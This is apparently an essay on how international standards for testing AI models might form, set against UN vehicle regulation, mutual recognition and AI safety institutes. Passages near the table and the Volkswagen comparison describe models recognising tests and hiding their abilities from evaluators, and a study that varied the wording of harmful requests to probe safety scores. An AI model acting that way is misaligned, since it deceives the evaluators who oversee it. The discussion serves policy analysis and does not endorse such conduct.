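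An AI model is harder to divide by market than a car's driving software. A developer trains one model for the world and would rather evaluate it once. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) therefore predicts that the AI Act's requirements will spread through companies that adopt the strictest rules they face. Developers can still delay a model's release in Europe or not release it there. Bradford says other governments copy EU law partly because it is precise and detailed, but the AI Act's duty to evaluate models is neither. The duty may well spread, but companies and governments will have to find an evaluation method elsewhere. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, neither an ISO certificate for managing AI nor alignment with NIST's framework proves that a company complies with the Act, and the EU changed several of the Act's deadlines in 2026.

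American influence over AI testing depends more on the developers being in the United States than on consumers. Their location is why the government could make Anthropic withdraw two models and could delay British access to new ones. Germany and Japan also have domestic carmakers, but neither country used this to stop foreign testers from getting a car.

### What mutual recognition adds

Mutual recognition gives countries a reason to agree on exact tests. Where countries don't accept one another's approvals, even a shared test device may not produce a shared test. Büthe and Mattli give the example of the "World Side Impact Dummy". Americans and Europeans were among those who agreed on it in 2004, but six years later American and European regulators still used different dummies, and makers of cars and airbags had to test twice.

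The 2020 regulation and AI testing both fit this explanation. In AI testing, no country has to accept another's results, and the Network's joint principles contain no numbers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report on 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements in a category that includes recognising other countries' AI certificates. But mutual recognition can't be enough on its own, because the UN's 2026 regulation falls under the same treaty as the 2020 one and has far fewer numbers.

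None of these explanations is sufficient alone. The most likely explanation is that a committee with a deadline takes usable text from whoever has it, and that countries whose companies, researchers and officials work together are more likely to have it. Mutual recognition makes governments want precise text, so text with numbers becomes more valuable. Market size matters more later, when companies decide whether to follow a rule outside the jurisdiction that made it. Six cases chosen with hindsight can't prove this, especially because failed proposals leave fewer traces than successful ones.

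### How AI models differ from cars

If this is right, the AI institutes' chances depend on whether anyone needs their text as badly as the UN's drafters needed Japan's.

| Condition | Automated vehicles | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to pass a test before sale | Yes under type approval, no in the United States | The EU requires an evaluation but sets no test; Britain and the United States formally require neither |
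| Bounded domain of use | Yes, the operational design domain | No, users can ask for almost anything |
| Shared accident data | Police, insurance and research records | Public databases and scattered reports |
| Developers | Many, in national and world associations | About a dozen with published safety policies |
| Speed of change | Years for a vehicle, less for its software | Months |
| Can the system recognise a test? | Yes, if engineers program it to | Yes, possibly without anyone intending it |

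The legal duty probably matters most, because an authority that has to approve or refuse a product needs written criteria to judge it by. A costly voluntary standard can still spread if a certificate is worth having. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, even though certification can cost more than $100,000 per site. But Cihon doubts the same would happen for safety in basic AI research, which is too far from anything a customer buys.

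When a system can receive an unlimited range of inputs, it is hard to say what passing a test proves. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. The study tested 11 models on 160 harmful requests, varying the wording and layout around each request in 20 ways. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one by 20.

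All 11 were fairly small open models. Another AI model marked the 35,200 answers, so some of the variation may come from the marking. But not all of it is noise. In the typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of versions compared differed significantly, while chance alone would produce about one in twenty.

Cars are now harder to test than the comparison with crash tests suggests. JAMA's decision to skip tests with more distant hidden cars is sound for braking, but less safe for the software that has to recognise the car. Testing automated driving falls somewhere between crash-testing a car and testing a chatbot, and Japan's recent worries about "end-to-end" driving models suggest that it is becoming more like testing a chatbot.

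JAMA could check its scenarios against national accident records, but the institutes have no similar data for AI. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six of the 24 countries it rated, compared with 14 for taking part in international standards work and sharing evaluation methods. The ratings are based on public documents, so they may be too high for countries that publish a lot. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests learning from civil aviation, where the law requires people to report incidents and authorities exchange the reports. It also warns that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy.

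Having fewer developers ought to make agreement easier, but it also means an institute loses much of what it wants to test if one company stops cooperating. As for speed, ISO typically revises its standards every five years, while the UK's institute raised its token limit for hacking tests fortyfold in about a year.

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. Investigators could look for the instruction and the people who wrote it, but a language model may come to identify a likely test without any such instruction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that even compulsory evaluation wouldn't be enough if a model could hide its abilities from the evaluators.

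### Will the institutes follow the same path?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that institutes that run evaluations will notice where a common method would help and can develop it together. The engineers of PEGASUS and SAKURA did roughly the same. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) adds that the institutes can speed up the work of bodies such as ISO by contributing money and expertise.

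*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three routes to international standards. A group of like-minded countries would be fast and have the expertise, but would lack legitimacy elsewhere. Talks between the United States, its partners and China would be moderately fast and legitimate. ISO's AI committee would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and have less technical expertise. Fort thinks the institutes could work on all three, and that other countries might copy the like-minded group's standards in an "AISI effect" modelled on the Brussels effect.

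The Network finished its guidance much faster than ISO usually finishes a standard, which supports Fort's view on speed. But Fort also expected like-minded countries to be good at agreeing on safety thresholds, and they haven't agreed on any. Vehicle negotiators did agree on thresholds in 2020, but only for slow motorway traffic, and they were working to a deadline under an existing treaty.

Developers' own tests are a serious rival to the institutes' methods. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced policies by November 2025 on how they would test and control their most capable models. Many of the measures are voluntary, and the policies often don't connect a model's abilities to real-world harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve such policies on 65 criteria, notes that legislation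 already draws on them. Company practice can therefore enter the law without going through an institute. In vehicle regulation, too, manufacturers now choose their own test scenarios and defend them in a safety case. But carmakers can base that case on established standards such as ISO 26262, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that AI developers lack comparable ones.

American power is the other possible explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments, and calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That early 2026 judgement now looks too harsh, because the Network completed its guidance that July, based largely on an American draft. The United States has therefore kept its influence over the text while doing less of the joint work. Developers also have to answer to its unpublished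 reviews of new models, but other governments can't adopt the methods used in those reviews because they can't read them.

For the most capable models, developers' own tests seem likely to be the default for now, with the institutes influencing how companies run and report them. A European ruling against a developer could change this, because the Commission would have to explain what was wrong with the evaluation. Other companies would then have a description of an adequate evaluation from the Commission, which can fine them.

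### Who is left out

Taking part in a standards committee takes money and staff time. Büthe and Mattli expect industry to outnumber everyone else for this reason, and note that rich countries hold the great majority of committee chairs and secretariats. The UN group on automated driving had secretaries from carmakers' associations, a standards body and an engineering society, but none from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. Road safety campaigners can still contribute, as the European Transport Safety Council does by submitting proposals, but they have fewer people and no test fleet.

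Kenya was the only African founding member of the Network of AI institutes. ISO's AI committee is much broader. In 2024, Fort counted 39 participating and 26 observing members, including several countries without an institute. Even the World Internet Conference's survey covers only three lower-middle- or low-income countries out of 24. The survey found that these countries were weakest in technical safety and evaluation and in accountability, so joining a committee wouldn't by itself enable them to check its work.

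These absences can affect the tests. JAMA compared its scenarios with accidents in Japan, Germany and the United States, which provides little evidence about roads where cars share the lane with handcarts and cattle. The Network's guidance does not cover multilingual testing, although its pilot had shown that a model can do much worse in Yoruba or Swahili.

International rules can also weaken people who had a voice at home. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that less powerful European groups may have even less say when European bodies adopt ISO texts, because experts from all over the world wrote those texts. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to the Brussels effect on similar grounds. A company may follow EU rules in another country only to avoid costs, so its compliance doesn't show that anyone there agreed to the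 rules.

Cihon reasonably defends expert committees, arguing that people accept standards because they reflect expert opinion and that the committees are good at resolving technical disputes. A researcher who joins a committee can change the text directly, whereas a parliament may hear a few experts and then ignore them. In principle, anyone with a stake can also take part, and Büthe and Mattli report that earlier complaints about secrecy have largely subsided.

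But technical arguments can also serve the interests of those who make them. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese safety association adopted a design standard that no foreign manufacturer met. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. The association withdrew the standard after American and European governments complained, but by then the season was nearly over. Cihon concedes that even sound technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, which benefit different parties. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a study of ISO, finds that political and strategic aims drive the organization's work as well as economic ones, and argues that such bodies increasingly need democratic legitimacy.

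The experts' answer is weakest on acceptable risk, because they can measure how fast people brake but not how many deaths a society should tolerate. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) recommends that regulators define acceptable risk using more than a death rate. The EU still leaves the overall safety target for driverless vehicles to each manufacturer.
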